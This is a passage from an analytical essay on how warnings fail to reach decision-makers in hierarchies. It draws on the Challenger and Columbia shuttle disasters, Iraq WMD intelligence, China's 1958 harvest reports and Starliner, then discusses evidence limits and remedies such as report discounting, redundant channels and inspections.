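
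The Rogers Commission, the presidential commission that investigated the Challenger accident, concluded that officials would very probably not have approved the launch if they had known all the facts. Others who studied much the same records put more weight on poor engineering judgment or on NASA's gradual acceptance of damage to the seals.

### Two rubber rings

Each booster's fuel was in four steel segments, which workers stacked at the launch site. At each "field joint" between segments, the rim of one segment fitted into a slot in the next, and two rubber O-rings closed the gap between the metal surfaces. Putty kept hot gas away from the rings. When the rocket ignited, the rising pressure was supposed to push the first ring into the gap within a fraction of a second. The second ring was a backup.

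In a 1977 test, the metal surfaces bent apart under pressure, although Thiokol had calculated that they would press together. This widened the gap just when the rings had to seal it. Leon Ray, an engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which supervised the boosters, called it "unacceptable" to leave the design unchanged. Ray also drafted two memos of protest, which the head of Marshall's solid rocket motor branch signed in 1978 and 1979. The Commission found no reply to them.

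In December 1982, Marshall reclassified the joint as "Criticality 1" because the second ring might not work, which meant a single failure could destroy the vehicle. Many managers at Marshall and Thiokol still believed that the second ring would work in all but exceptional cases.

Cold makes rubber stiff and slow to spring back. In 1985, Thiokol engineers squeezed a ring between two plates and then moved the plates apart, much as the joint would open at ignition. At 100°F (38°C) the ring stayed in contact with the metal. At 75°F (24°C) it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F (10°C) it still hadn't regained contact when the engineers stopped the test after ten minutes. Thiokol sent these results to Marshall that August.

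### How damage became acceptable

NASA reviewed each flight at four levels, starting with Level IV, where contractors such as Thiokol certified in writing that their equipment was ready. Level III consisted of project managers at NASA's centers, including Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at Marshall. Aldrich was at Level II and Moore was at Level I, where the process ended with a Flight Readiness Review about two weeks before launch.

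The designers had not expected hot gas to touch the O-rings. On the shuttle's second flight, in 1981, gas eroded 0.053 inches of a ring about a quarter of an inch thick, but nobody discussed this in the reviews for the third flight. The tenth flight, in February 1984, also came back with damaged rings, and Thiokol then calculated that gas could erode a ring by at most 0.090 inches. In a laboratory test, a ring with 0.095 inches cut away still sealed. NASA accepted this margin of about 5 percent and kept flying.

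NASA's leak test may have made the damage more common. Technicians blew air between the two rings before each flight, and from the tenth flight on they used a higher pressure in the field joints to make sure the putty wasn't hiding a leak. The air blew holes in the putty, and jets of hot gas could then pass through them to the rings.

An appendix to the Commission's report, *Flight Readiness Review Treatment of O-ring Problems*, traces what each level heard about the damage. Managers first called it "acceptable", then "allowable", and by September 1985 "within experience base". A flight on 26 November 1985 eroded rings in both nozzle joints, where each booster's casing meets its exhaust nozzle. A review board at Marshall heard about the damage on 2 December. Two days later, Mulloy told a higher board that the rings had performed within the experience base. On 11 December, Level I heard that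 there had been no anomalies on the flight. Aldrich later testified that the booster project no longer classified erosion as an anomaly, so nobody entered it in the system that would have brought it to his office.

The connection with temperature got lost in a similar way. Before the flight of 24 January 1985, the rings had cooled to 53°F (12°C), the lowest temperature of any flight up to then. Afterward, inspectors found jet-black soot between the two rings, where gas had blown past the first. Thiokol told Marshall that low temperature had made this more likely, and an 18-page briefing on 12 February included the point. The Commission found that the single page Level I received on the problem nine days later called the risk acceptable and didn't mention temperature.

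The worst erosion occurred on a flight in April 1985, when the first ring in a nozzle joint never sealed and lost 0.171 inches, almost twice the supposed maximum. Gas also eroded the second ring. In response, Mulloy imposed a launch constraint in July, a formal requirement to resolve a problem or justify flying with it. He then waived the constraint for six flights in a row. NASA's rules required him to report launch constraints to Level II, but neither Aldrich nor Moore knew about this one.

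In December, Marshall asked Thiokol to close long-standing problems. Thiokol engineer Brian Russell drafted a request to close the O-ring problem, although nobody had solved it. When the Commission's chairman asked why, Russell answered, "Because I was asked to do it." Mulloy testified that he rejected the request, but on 23 January 1986 Marshall staff mistakenly marked the problem closed. The tracking system therefore gave no reminder of it before Challenger's launch five days later.

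### The evening of 27 January

NASA postponed the launch on 27 January because of crosswinds and planned to try again at 9:38 the next morning. Forecasters expected about 26°F (−3°C) at that time. A Marshall manager asked Thiokol whether the cold worried anyone, and engineers at its plant in Utah met that afternoon to discuss it.

The Commission's hearings revealed that two Marshall managers came away with different impressions of the first conference call, which began at 5:45 p.m. Florida time. Judson Lovingood thought Thiokol was recommending a delay. His superior, Stanley Reinartz, thought it was raising questions that needed more study. Lovingood suggested including Marshall's director, William Lucas, in the next call and alerting Aldrich. Reinartz went to Lucas's motel room and told him about Thiokol's concern, but did not mention either suggestion. Reinartz later confirmed that he had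 decided not to take the matter to Level II.

Thirty-four people took part in the second call, which began at 8:45. Thiokol engineer Roger Boisjoly explained that cold rings would be harder and would take longer to seal. When someone asked him to quantify the concern, he could say only that the cold was moving "away from goodness". Another participant pointed out that gas had also blown past the rings on a flight at 75°F. Boisjoly replied that the flight at 53°F had left far more soot. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president for engineering, then recommended not launching with the rings below 53°F, because no shuttle had flown with colder ones.

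Mulloy asked Joe Kilminster, who ran Thiokol's booster program, for his opinion, and Kilminster declined to recommend a launch. Mulloy argued that the data did not change the existing case for flying, since the second ring would seal if the first did not. He also cited two tests in which a ring had sealed at 30°F, although the tests used a laboratory device rather than an actual joint. George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at Marshall, said he was "appalled" by Thiokol's recommendation but would not launch against it.

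The proposed limit of 53°F was easy to attack because it was just the temperature of the coldest previous flight. Mulloy objected that Thiokol was inventing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, testified that he could see why NASA questioned the limit, but he couldn't understand how NASA could accept a launch below 40°F, the lowest temperature for which anyone claimed the booster was qualified.

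At about 10:30 Kilminster asked for five minutes to talk privately, and the Thiokol group in Utah muted its line for half an hour. Boisjoly showed photographs of the soot again, and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, sketched the joint for the managers. Both stopped when they saw they weren't persuading them. Jerald Mason, the most senior manager in the room, told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Mason, Lund, Kilminster and another vice president, Calvin Wiggins, then decided to recommend launching. Boisjoly testified that no engineer had spoken in favor of it.

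Lund later explained that Thiokol normally had to convince Marshall that a booster was ready to fly. That evening the managers instead tried to prove that it would fail, and they couldn't. The Commission concluded that the managers reversed their position to accommodate a major customer. Mason denied that Hardy's remark had influenced him much, but Lund said it had made him wonder what he had missed.

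When the call resumed, Kilminster read out the new recommendation. Reinartz asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke. Boisjoly testified that he had already done all he could and that managers had a right to make the decision.

### What the levels above heard

Half an hour later, Mulloy and Reinartz called Aldrich about the ships that would collect the boosters from the sea. Bad weather was driving the ships toward shore, so NASA might lose the boosters' parachutes. They also talked briefly about ice on the launch pad, but Mulloy did not mention the discussion with Thiokol. He later told the Commission that the discussion concerned a Level III matter, that the matter had been resolved, and that no launch rule had been broken.

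| Who | What they heard before the launch |
|---|---|
| Marshall managers on the call | Thiokol's advice not to launch below 53°F, the engineers' reasons, and the reversal, but not the argument on the muted line |
| William Lucas, director of Marshall | Some people at Thiokol had opposed launching below 53°F, but everyone now agreed that there was no problem |
| Arnold Aldrich, Level II | Recovery ships and ice |
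| Jesse Moore, Level I | Nothing about Thiokol's objections |

Lucas did hear about the advice when Mulloy and Reinartz spoke to him at about 5 a.m. and showed him the fax in which Kilminster recommended launching. Lucas wasn't in the formal chain of approval and did not tell Aldrich or Moore. He testified that he would have objected if he had known that nearly all of Thiokol's engineers opposed the launch. So even if someone had told Aldrich that there had been a concern and that Thiokol had settled it, the launch might still have gone ahead.

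A second warning that morning became milder on its way up. Ice had formed on the launch tower, and engineers at Rockwell, which built the shuttle's orbiter, could not predict where it would go at ignition. Rocco Petrone, who led Rockwell's shuttle division from California, told his managers in Florida to make sure NASA understood that Rockwell thought it was not safe to launch. At the 9 a.m. meeting, one of them, Robert Glaysher, instead told NASA that Rockwell could not assure that it was safe. Aldrich remembered Glaysher describing a small additional risk and not asking NASA to stop. The Commission found Rockwell's warning ambiguous but also criticized NASA's response. The ice did not cause the accident.

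### Flights without damage

During the discussion on 27 January, the managers compared the temperatures of flights with damaged O-rings. Field joints had heat damage on seven flights, at 53, 57, 58, 63, 70, 70 and 75°F. These temperatures were spread fairly evenly, so cold seemed to make little difference. The Commission later included the flights without damage and found that every flight at 63°F or below had damage, compared with only three of the 20 flights at 66°F or above.

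One of those 20 shouldn't count, because its boosters sank and nobody could inspect them. The table leaves it out and also shows whether the pattern depends on how one counts. The last column gives the probability that all four cold flights would have had damage if temperature made no difference and the total number of damaged flights were the same.

| Flights and joints counted | Damaged at 63°F or below | Damaged at 66°F or above | Chance of this if temperature made no difference |
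|---|---|---|---|
| Field joints, all flights | 4 of 4 | 3 of 19 | 0.4% |
| Field joints, only flights after the leak test changed | 4 of 4 | 2 of 11 | 1.1% |
| Field and nozzle joints, all flights | 4 of 4 | 10 of 19 | 11% |

All four cold flights took place after NASA raised the pressure of the leak test, so the test might have caused the damage. But the second row shows that the pattern remains among flights after that change. The pattern is much weaker in the third row, because nozzle joints were often damaged in warm weather too. Someone looking at all the O-ring damage together could reasonably have missed the effect of cold on the field joints, one of which failed on Challenger.

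In a statistical study after the accident, Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley (1989), in *Risk Analysis of the Space Shuttle*, estimated how strong the effect was. They used logistic regression, which finds the curve that best relates a probability to another quantity. If p is the chance that a given field joint's first ring suffers heat damage and t is the temperature in degrees Fahrenheit, their curve is

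ln[p/(1 − p)] = 5.085 − 0.1156t.

At 60°F, the estimated chance of damage to each ring is 14 percent, so on average about one of the six field joints would have a damaged ring. At 31°F, the temperature of Challenger's joints, the chance is 82 percent, or about five of the six. Most damaged rings still sealed, so the researchers also estimated how often damage would lead to the failure of both rings in a joint. They estimated that the probability of a catastrophic failure was at least 13 percent at 31°F, compared with about 2 percent at 60°F.

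These figures are very uncertain because they extend the curve 22 degrees below the coldest previous flight. But they show why it mattered whether people had to prove that the launch was safe or that it would fail. A 13 percent chance of disaster is far too high for a launch to be considered safe, but it doesn't prove that the launch will fail.

### Could the engineers have drawn the right chart?

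Edward Tufte, an expert on presenting data, argued in *Visual Explanations* (1997) that Thiokol's engineers had reached the right conclusion but obscured the evidence for it with bad charts. Their chart of O-ring temperatures listed several ground tests but only two earlier flights, at 53°F and 75°F. Gas had blown past the rings on both, so readers could object that temperature didn't matter. Tufte graphed damage against temperature for every earlier flight, showing that the forecast for Challenger was far colder than any of them.

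Wade Robison, Boisjoly and two colleagues replied in a 2002 paper that the engineers didn't have the temperatures needed for such a graph. They also objected that Tufte mixed ring temperatures with air temperatures and combined erosion and soot in a single damage score. The engineers' argument was about gas blowing past a ring that sealed too slowly, and soot was the important evidence for that.

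The reply is convincing about that evening. The engineers learned of the forecast in the afternoon and had to present their case within hours, and Thiokol had to calculate the ring temperatures rather than simply read them. The reply is less convincing about the preceding year. Thiokol had suspected the cold since early 1985, had records of the damage on each flight, and could have obtained the weather data. The Commission found that neither Thiokol nor NASA had carefully analyzed the whole flight history. A better chart might also have had less influence than Tufte supposed, since the Marshall managers already knew the physical argument and rejected it.

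### One in a hundred or one in 100,000?

The managers may have found the warning harder to believe because they thought the shuttle was extremely safe. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the Commission's report, the physicist Richard Feynman noted that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. The higher estimates generally came from working engineers, and the very low ones from managers. At 1 in 100,000, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for almost 300 years and expect to lose only one.

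Feynman also collected estimates for the shuttle's main engines, which worked properly on Challenger's last flight:

| Source of the estimate | Chance of engine failure on a mission |
|---|---|
| Independent engineer consulting for NASA | 1 or 2 in 100 |
| Engineers at Marshall | 1 in 300 |
| Engineers at Rocketdyne, the manufacturer | 1 in 10,000 |
| NASA management | 1 in 100,000 |

The risk estimates of Marshall's engineers and the managers they reported to differed by a factor of more than 300, which suggests that the engineers' doubts did not get through. But estimates did not differ only by rank, because Rocketdyne's engineers were also much more optimistic than Marshall's. Feynman was unsure whether NASA's managers exaggerated the shuttle's reliability for their own colleagues or for outsiders, so their figure may not be what they privately believed.

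The shuttle's record could not justify such confidence. If the risk per flight is 1 in 100, the chance of 24 flights without a disaster is 79 percent, so 24 successes only slightly favor a risk of 1 in 100,000 over one of 1 in 100. By the time NASA retired the fleet in 2011, it had lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or about one loss per 68 flights.

Feynman objected to treating partial damage as a safety margin. Officials spoke of "a safety factor of three" because gas had burned only a third of the way to the depth at which a ring would fail. Feynman compared this to a bridge whose beam cracks a third of the way through under a normal load. The engineers designed the beam not to crack, so the crack means the design has failed, even if the bridge still stands.

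### Three explanations

The Rogers Commission emphasized poor communication and a flawed decision process. It criticized a tendency among Marshall's managers to try to solve serious problems internally instead of reporting them. The testimony of Aldrich and Moore strongly supports this account of the evening before the launch, and the missing launch constraint supports it for the preceding months.

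The House Committee on Science and Technology's *Investigation of the Challenger Accident* (1986) instead identified the fundamental problem as poor technical decisions over several years by senior people at NASA and its contractors, who had plenty of information about the joint. NASA headquarters had approved flying with the Criticality 1 joint in 1983. In 1984 it ordered a review of the seals, which took well over a year. On 19 August 1985, Thiokol and Marshall managers briefed headquarters on every case of erosion so far. They called the lack of a good backup seal in the field joints "most critical", but concluded that it was safe to keep flying.

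The Commission found that the briefing was detailed enough to require a repair before the next flight, yet NASA flew five more missions before Challenger. Poor communication alone does not easily explain that. But the briefing did not go through Aldrich's office, and its conclusions included no warning against launching in the cold. Headquarters could therefore have known that the joint was dangerous without knowing that 28 January was an unusually bad day to fly.

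In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan asked why competent people kept making such decisions and argued that they had mostly followed NASA's rules. Engineers investigated each case of damage, found a reason to consider it tolerable, and presented that reason for review. According to Psych Safety's summary of the book, Vaughan rejected the popular account that managers under pressure knowingly risked the crew's lives. She called what happened the normalization of deviance, in which people gradually come to see departures from what they once expected as normal. Hond (2025), in *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, explains that the repairs seemed to work because the shuttle kept returning.

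Vaughan used the term "structural secrecy" for the way an organization's structure hides the meaning of information even when nobody is trying to conceal it. At NASA, specialists understood the details of the joint, while the people above them saw summaries of many systems. Each summary compared the latest damage with earlier damage that reviewers had already accepted. To understand "within experience base", a reader would have needed to know how much that experience had changed since 1981. Vaughan agrees with Wilensky that specialization and hierarchy can keep leaders ignorant without anyone lying. She also blamed a "culture of production", in which meeting schedules and budgets was an ordinary part of doing the job well.

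Mulloy's testimony fits Vaughan's account, because he openly defended his silence as correct procedure. So does the behavior of Thiokol's engineers, who helped justify continued flights until the evening before the accident. Even Boisjoly told the Commission that he had been comfortable flying under normal conditions. But the claim that managers followed the rules is not entirely right, since they should have reported the launch constraint to Level II. Aldrich also testified that the rules required managers to bring critical problems to him and to Moore. Mulloy's silence complied with that requirement only if he had judged that the problem was no longer critical.

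Not everyone at Thiokol had come to see the damage as normal. In July 1985 Boisjoly warned Lund in a memo that a failed field joint could cause "a catastrophe of the highest order". Robert Ebeling, another Thiokol engineer, began an October report on the slow progress of repairs with the word "HELP!" and came to believe the company should stop shipping boosters. When a member of the Commission asked whether he had voiced this concern, Ebeling answered, "Unfortunately, not to the right people." Normalization therefore explains the managers' confidence better than it explains why the engineers' alarm did not reach headquarters.

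The House committee's and Vaughan's explanations are largely compatible, since repeatedly accepting damage is one way to arrive at poor technical judgment. Together they explain better than the Commission's account why NASA was still flying with a defective joint in 1986. The Commission better explains why Moore and Aldrich approved the coldest launch so far without knowing that engineers disagreed about whether the cold made it unsafe.

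### Which failures were failures of reporting?

The plainest omission came during the late-night call to Aldrich, when Mulloy and Reinartz knew about Thiokol's objection and could have told him in a sentence, but didn't. Mulloy similarly failed to report the launch constraint. Someone also left the reference to temperature out of the February 1985 review while cutting 18 pages to one, but may not have meant to hide anything.

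Kilminster's final recommendation is a case of uncertainty absorption. He acknowledged in his fax that the rings would be about 20 degrees colder than on any earlier flight and would take longer to seal, but he did not mention that four managers had overruled the engineers who objected. He presented the result as Thiokol's assessment, and Reinartz described it to Lucas as unanimous. The phrases "acceptable risk" and "within experience base" had a similar effect in earlier reviews, because they replaced measurements and doubtful calculations with a verdict.

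Other failures had little to do with reporting. Nobody had compared damage with temperature across all flights, so there was no result to pass upward, and this was not an intelligence failure in Wilensky's sense. Headquarters received a detailed account of the erosion in August 1985 and chose to keep flying. Mulloy and Hardy heard the case against launching directly from the engineers who had made the charts and still weren't persuaded.

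It is uncertain whether fuller reporting on the night before the launch would have saved the crew. Lucas and the launch director, James Thomas, both testified that they would have opposed the launch if they had known more, but they said so after the accident. Hardy's statement during the call that he would not launch against the contractor's advice is better evidence because he made it beforehand. If Thiokol's managers had kept to their first recommendation, the launch would probably have stopped at Level III, even if Aldrich and Moore had never learned why the engineers were worried.

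## Do other disasters show the same failures of reporting?

NASA lost a second space shuttle, Columbia, in 2003. About 82 seconds after liftoff on 16 January, a piece of insulating foam broke off the fuel tank and made a hole in the front edge of the left wing. When Columbia re-entered the atmosphere on 1 February, hot air entered through the hole and the shuttle broke up, killing all seven astronauts. Engineers had noticed the strike on the second day of the flight and tried to get pictures of the damage.

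### Columbia

The launch film showed that the foam strike was bigger than any before it, but not exactly where the foam had hit. The US military could photograph a shuttle in orbit. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) describes three separate requests for these pictures. On the second day of the flight, the head of the group reviewing the film asked Wayne Hale, a shuttle manager. On the sixth day, a manager at a contractor asked Lambert Austin, another NASA manager. That same day, the Debris Assessment Team, the engineers analyzing the strike, made its own request through its co-chair, Rodney Rocha, who emailed a manager in the engineering department.

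Hale and Austin both contacted the Defense Department. On the seventh day Linda Ham, who chaired the mission's management team, tried to find out who had a "requirement" for the pictures. The managers she asked said they had none, and NASA withdrew the request within 90 minutes of making it. According to the Board's day-by-day account, which Spaceflight Now reprints, Ham never asked the Debris Assessment Team.

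The team took the withdrawal as a final answer to its own request. A manager had told the other co-chair that NASA would seek pictures only if they were a "mandatory need", and most members couldn't explain what that meant. They had to show that the damage was bad before they could get the pictures they needed to assess it. Rocha wrote an email calling the refusal "bordering on irresponsible", but didn't send it because he didn't want to jump the chain of command.

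On 24 January the team presented its analysis in a 40-minute briefing. An hour later Don McCormack, the manager it had briefed, summarized the analysis for Ham's team in about three minutes. He mentioned "a lot of uncertainty" about the size of the foam and where it had hit, but said the analysis did not indicate a burn-through. Ham asked whether the damage would just mean repairs after landing, and McCormack said it would. The official minutes of the meeting left out the foam strike.

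The engineers had estimated the damage with a computer model called Crater, which earlier engineers had calibrated on debris of about 3 cubic inches. The team estimated the foam's volume at up to 1,920 cubic inches, 640 times as large. One of the team's slides, titled "Review of Test Data Indicates Conservatism for Tile Penetration", gave this comparison in its last line. Edward Tufte, who also criticized Thiokol's charts, suggested that the title should have called the models irrelevant.

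The slide hid the main weakness of the analysis, but it wasn't why NASA took no pictures, because managers had withdrawn the request two days earlier. The engineers had also discounted alarming results. The Crater model predicted damage deeper than the wing's protective tiles, but they reasoned that it usually overestimated damage and that the lower layer of each tile was tougher. A manager who sat through all 40 minutes would still have heard their conclusion that the strike did not endanger the flight. Withdrawing the request probably did more harm than shortening the briefing, because pictures could have shown that the engineers were wrong.

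Some warnings were also softened. Bob Daugherty, a NASA engineer in Virginia, worried that the foam might have damaged the landing gear, and arranged after-hours simulations of a landing with two flat tires. He sent the most worrying scenarios only to his own managers and a few engineers, while the favorable results went to a wider audience.

Ham had said early on that there wasn't much anyone could do about damage during the flight, which gave her little reason to look for it. When the Board later asked NASA to check this, NASA found that it could have had another shuttle, Atlantis, ready by 10 February, and that Columbia's crew could have survived in orbit until 15 February. A rescue would have required managers to establish the damage before the seventh day of the flight. Pictures from the request they withdrew that morning might have arrived slightly too late, but the first request had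 come five days earlier.

### Iraq's weapons

Columbia's managers at least heard that the analysis was uncertain. In October 2002, US intelligence agencies stated in a National Intelligence Estimate, their most authoritative kind of joint assessment, that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear program. The United States and Britain invaded in 2003, and inspectors found no stockpiles. According to *IRAQ INTELLIGENCE FAILURES* (Kerr, 2004), the Senate Intelligence Committee concluded that these judgments went further than the evidence behind them or had too little evidence to support them.

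The committee called one of the errors "layering". Analysts built new assessments on earlier ones "without carrying forward the uncertainties of the underlying judgments", in a passage quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *CIA Iraq ‘Failures’ Condemned*. The estimate of Iraq's chemical weapons shows how this can happen. Satellite pictures of Iraqi ammunition depots showed a type of tanker truck that analysts associated with chemical weapons. They inferred that Iraq was moving such weapons, then that it had restarted production, and then that its stockpile had grown.

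If each inference had a 70 percent chance of being right given the one before, the chance that all three were right would be about 34 percent. But an analyst who treated renewed production as fact would put the chance of a growing stockpile at 70 percent.

The policymakers at the top therefore received firm conclusions, and the agencies did not adequately explain how uncertain those judgments were, according to excerpts from the committee's report posted on OnTheIssues.

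In September 2002, the British government published a dossier claiming that Iraq could deploy weapons of mass destruction within 45 minutes. Intelligence officials understood this to mean short-range battlefield weapons, but the dossier did not explain that. The Butler Review, an official inquiry, concluded in 2004 that the claim should not have been included, The Independent reported. The inquiry also criticized officials for not making the limits of the intelligence clear, according to the Arms Control Association's *IRAQ INTELLIGENCE FAILURES* (2004). The Carnegie Endowment (2004) found that US officials also dropped caveats and probabilities from their public statements.

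These public versions went to voters and legislators rather than to the leaders, who had access to fuller assessments. The dropped caveats are good evidence of what happens when people shorten a report for a new audience, but layering is a better example of distortion as reports move up a hierarchy.

It is less clear how far pressure from above contributed. The Butler Review found no deliberate distortion by politicians, according to the Acronym Institute. Senator Jay Rockefeller, the Senate committee's senior Democrat, argued that alarming public statements by the president and his top officials had pressured the analysts. The analysts could have written the same estimate whether they felt such pressure or simply trusted earlier assessments.

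Better reporting would have had limited benefits here. If analysts had passed on their uncertainty, leaders would have learned that the evidence was weak, but not that Iraq had no weapons. The CIA had no human source of its own in Iraq reporting on these weapons after 1998, so much of the information leaders needed was never collected.

### China's harvest of 1958

In China, many officials who sent up false figures knew they were false. In 1958 Mao Zedong began the Great Leap Forward, a campaign to industrialize the country quickly and move farmers into large communes. Local officials competed to please him by reporting record harvests. In June, officials in Henan province reported a wheat yield equal to about 15 tonnes per hectare. By September the highest reported wheat yield was 64 tonnes per hectare, and officials in Guangdong had reported 450 tonnes for rice, compared with a world average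 of about 5 today.

All 22 Chinese provinces listed in *Information Distortion in Hierarchical Organizations* (Fan, Xiong and Zhou, 2016) exaggerated their 1958 grain harvests to the central government, by amounts ranging from 13.4 percent in Jilin to 307.8 percent in Shandong. Sichuan, the most populous province, reported double its actual harvest.

Leaders in Beijing knew about the exaggeration and tried to correct for it. In November 1958 Tan Zhenlin, the vice premier in charge of agriculture, estimated the national harvest at 425 million tons after allowing for inflated reports, and guaranteed at least 375 million. A later recalculation put it at 200 million. No single discount could have corrected the provincial figures, because the provinces exaggerated by different amounts. Halving them all would have put Jilin's harvest at 57 percent of the true amount and Shandong's at 204 percent.

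Lower levels of government had more accurate figures. Xue Muqiao, who ran the national statistics bureau, advised provincial statisticians to report whatever pleased their provincial leaders, but to keep the real numbers in case Beijing asked for them. Few people wanted to volunteer those numbers, especially after Mao purged the defense minister, Peng Dehuai, in 1959 for criticizing the Great Leap Forward and the false reports.

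The government cut the area sown with grain by about 10 percent in 1959 because it believed the country had too much. That year the harvest fell by 15 percent, but the government collected more grain from the provinces than in 1958 and exported a record 4.16 million tons. The famine of 1959 to 1961 killed between 16 and 30 million people.

Fan and colleagues used grain shipments to test who knew about the famine. Beijing decided how much grain to take out of each province, while provincial officials decided how much of what they had collected to sell back to the villages. In 1959, officials in the worst-hit provinces were already selling more back. Beijing did not systematically take less from those provinces until 1961, although it had done so promptly after floods in 1954 and 1956. Fan and colleagues conclude that provincial officials knew about the famine and Beijing did not.

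The delay may have had other causes. A reform in 1958 had based each province's transfers on 1957 levels, which may have made the transfers slower to adjust. Famine relief also meant admitting that Mao's policy had failed, while flood relief did not. Fan and colleagues reply that knowingly ignoring so many deaths would have been political suicide for Mao, and that he reversed the policy once he understood what was happening. But a few local officials reported shortages in 1959, and Beijing told them to find their own solutions. The shipments therefore show that the provinces acted on the famine about two years before Beijing did, but not that Beijing knew nothing about it.

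### Starliner

In June 2024 Boeing's new Starliner capsule carried two astronauts to the International Space Station. Five of its thrusters failed on the approach, but four recovered and the capsule docked. NASA brought Starliner back empty that September, and the astronauts returned on another spacecraft in March 2025. In February 2026 the agency published its investigation and classified the flight as a Type A mishap, its most serious category.

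The Space Review's *We failed them* recounts that tests before Starliner's first uncrewed flight in 2019 showed that the thrusters might get hotter than their approved limits, and that thrusters then failed on both uncrewed flights. NASA accepted the risk for the crewed flight without solving the problem. The investigators concluded that by doing so, NASA had effectively mischaracterized how severe the risk was. NASA had come to accept damage to Challenger's seals in a similar way.

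While the astronauts were at the station, engineers and managers argued over whether Starliner could bring them home. Many thought the program's leaders had already made up their minds, and some stopped objecting. *NASA Issues Investigative Report About Starliner Failure* (Roberto, 2026) quotes one interviewee who recalled people asking "Why bother?" Selective sharing of data added to mistrust between NASA and Boeing, according to SpaceQ's *starliner report investigation reveals thruster flaws and schedule pressure*.

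But groups outside the program used formal procedures to obtain more analysis, and enough of the objections got through that NASA decided not to put the astronauts on the capsule. During its return another thruster failed, leaving only one that could control movement in the same direction. If that one had failed too, anyone aboard would have died.

Starliner is a weaker example of information loss than Columbia. The investigators named three root causes: NASA's hands-off approach to the contract, Boeing's poor systems engineering, and a desire to have two companies flying astronauts. Because of its hands-off approach, NASA never gathered enough information about the capsule, so there was less to report up the hierarchy.

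### What can such cases prove?

An inquiry can establish that somebody knew something, that the decision-maker didn't hear it, and sometimes where it got lost. The emails and recordings from Columbia's flight are especially good evidence because people made them before they knew how the flight would end. But like most of Wilensky's cases, all four cases ended badly, so they can't show how often organizations lose important warnings or whether losing them causes disasters.

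Researchers who look for patterns across accidents face the same problem. *Recurring Causes of Human Spaceflight Mishaps during Flight Tests and Early Operations* (Barth, Lilley and colleagues, 2020) identifies causes that recurred across selected mishap investigations. Such a list is useful for deciding what to check, but it leaves out the flights that went well, as did the comparison of damaged seals before Challenger's launch.

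Hindsight also makes the crucial warning look more obvious than it was. In experiments the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff published in 1975, people who knew how a historical episode had ended thought that ending had been more predictable than did people who didn't know. Before the Columbia accident, foam from the same part of the tank had come off on at least three flights, all of which landed safely. NASA's list of critical items contained 5,396 hazards, and NASA had formally agreed to keep flying despite 3,233 that could destroy a shuttle and kill its crew. Spending five minutes on each of those 3,233 would take a manager almost seven 40-hour weeks.

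Inquiries also rarely count the warnings that somebody was right to filter out. In an invented example, employees raise 1,000 warnings in a year, of which 10 concern real dangers, and managers handle them as follows:

| | Passed to the top | Filtered out |
|---|---|---|
| Real dangers | 7 | 3 |
| False alarms | 99 | 891 |

If one of the three missed dangers causes a disaster, investigators will find the ignored warning and may recommend that managers pass on everything. They are less likely to notice the 891 false alarms that the same managers filtered out. If managers passed on every warning, the chief executive would have to read 1,000 instead of 106, and might overlook more than three of the real dangers.

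To find out whether managers filter badly, researchers would need to collect warnings before anyone knows what will happen. They would follow each one up the hierarchy and compare how many real dangers and how many false alarms reach the top. To find out whether poor reporting causes disasters, they would also need to compare similar organizations, or similar periods in one organization, that differ in how well warnings reach the top.

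Some researchers have made parts of this comparison. Fan and colleagues looked at mildly and severely affected provinces, and at years with and without famine. The studies of banks in Argentina and India included ordinary loans as well as those that went bad. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board studied organizations that seemed to handle high risks reliably, such as the US Navy's nuclear submarine program. But the Board chose them for their good records, so it also knew the outcomes before looking for the causes.

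None of these studies followed both good and bad warnings to the top of the organization. Doing so would be difficult even with complete records, because someone would have to decide which warnings were right. A safe landing doesn't prove that a warning was wrong, since a shuttle with a dangerous fault can get home by luck. Experts would have to judge each warning on the evidence available at the time, without knowing how the flight ended.

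## Which remedies bring more information to the top, and at what cost?

A chief executive who suspects that reports understate problems can correct for it. For example, if repairs usually finish late, the executive can add a few weeks to every date the team leaders give. This needs no new staff or rules, but it works badly when some team leaders are more optimistic than others or when the leaders notice the adjustment.

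### Discounting optimistic reports

Two team leaders at the elevator company each have a repair that will take 10 weeks. The candid one wants the production director to believe 10 weeks, and the optimist wants the director to believe 8. At first they report those numbers. The director can't tell which leader is the optimist, but knows from experience that repairs take on average 11 percent longer than reported, and so adds 11 percent to both figures. The director then believes the candid leader needs 11.1 weeks and the optimist 8.9, although both need 10.

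Then the leaders work out that the director is correcting their estimates. The candid one writes 9 weeks so that the director will arrive at 10, and the optimist writes 7.2. The director sees that repairs now overrun the estimates by more, and raises the correction.

| Round | Candid leader writes | Optimist writes | Director adds | Director believes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 weeks | 8 weeks | 11% | 11.1 and 8.9 weeks |
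| 2 | 9 weeks | 7.2 weeks | 23% | 11.1 and 8.9 weeks |
| 3 | 8.1 weeks | 6.5 weeks | 37% | 11.1 and 8.9 weeks |

The director's beliefs are equally wrong in every round, while the reports get further from the truth. If a new team leader arrived in round 3 and honestly reported needing 10 weeks, the director would think the team needed almost 14.

The director could do better by keeping a record for each leader. In round 1, that would mean adding 25 percent to the optimist's figures and nothing to the candid leader's. Such records are possible for repair dates, because everyone eventually sees when a repair finishes, but not for rare safety warnings. A uniform correction also makes some reports less accurate, since about a fifth of the status reports in Snow, Keil and Wallace's survey of software projects were more pessimistic than the manager's real opinion.

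### More than one way to hear

An executive can get the same information from another source instead of guessing how much a report has changed. Downs argued that overlapping channels and ways of bypassing middle managers look inefficient, but that people at the top need them to check how much the official channels distort information.

If a warning has a 40 percent chance of getting through the ordinary chain and the same chance of getting through a separate safety department, it has a 64 percent chance of arriving by at least one route, provided the two routes fail independently. If the safety department works from the team leader's half page, which leaves out the parking garage, the chief executive won't learn about the garage by either route.

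Direct inspection avoids this problem and can also make reports more honest. If managers lose five times as much reputation when they are caught hiding a fault as when they report it, a chief executive who inspects a random quarter of all sites makes honesty the better choice at every site. This assumes that inspectors find the faults that exist and that managers can't predict which sites they will visit.

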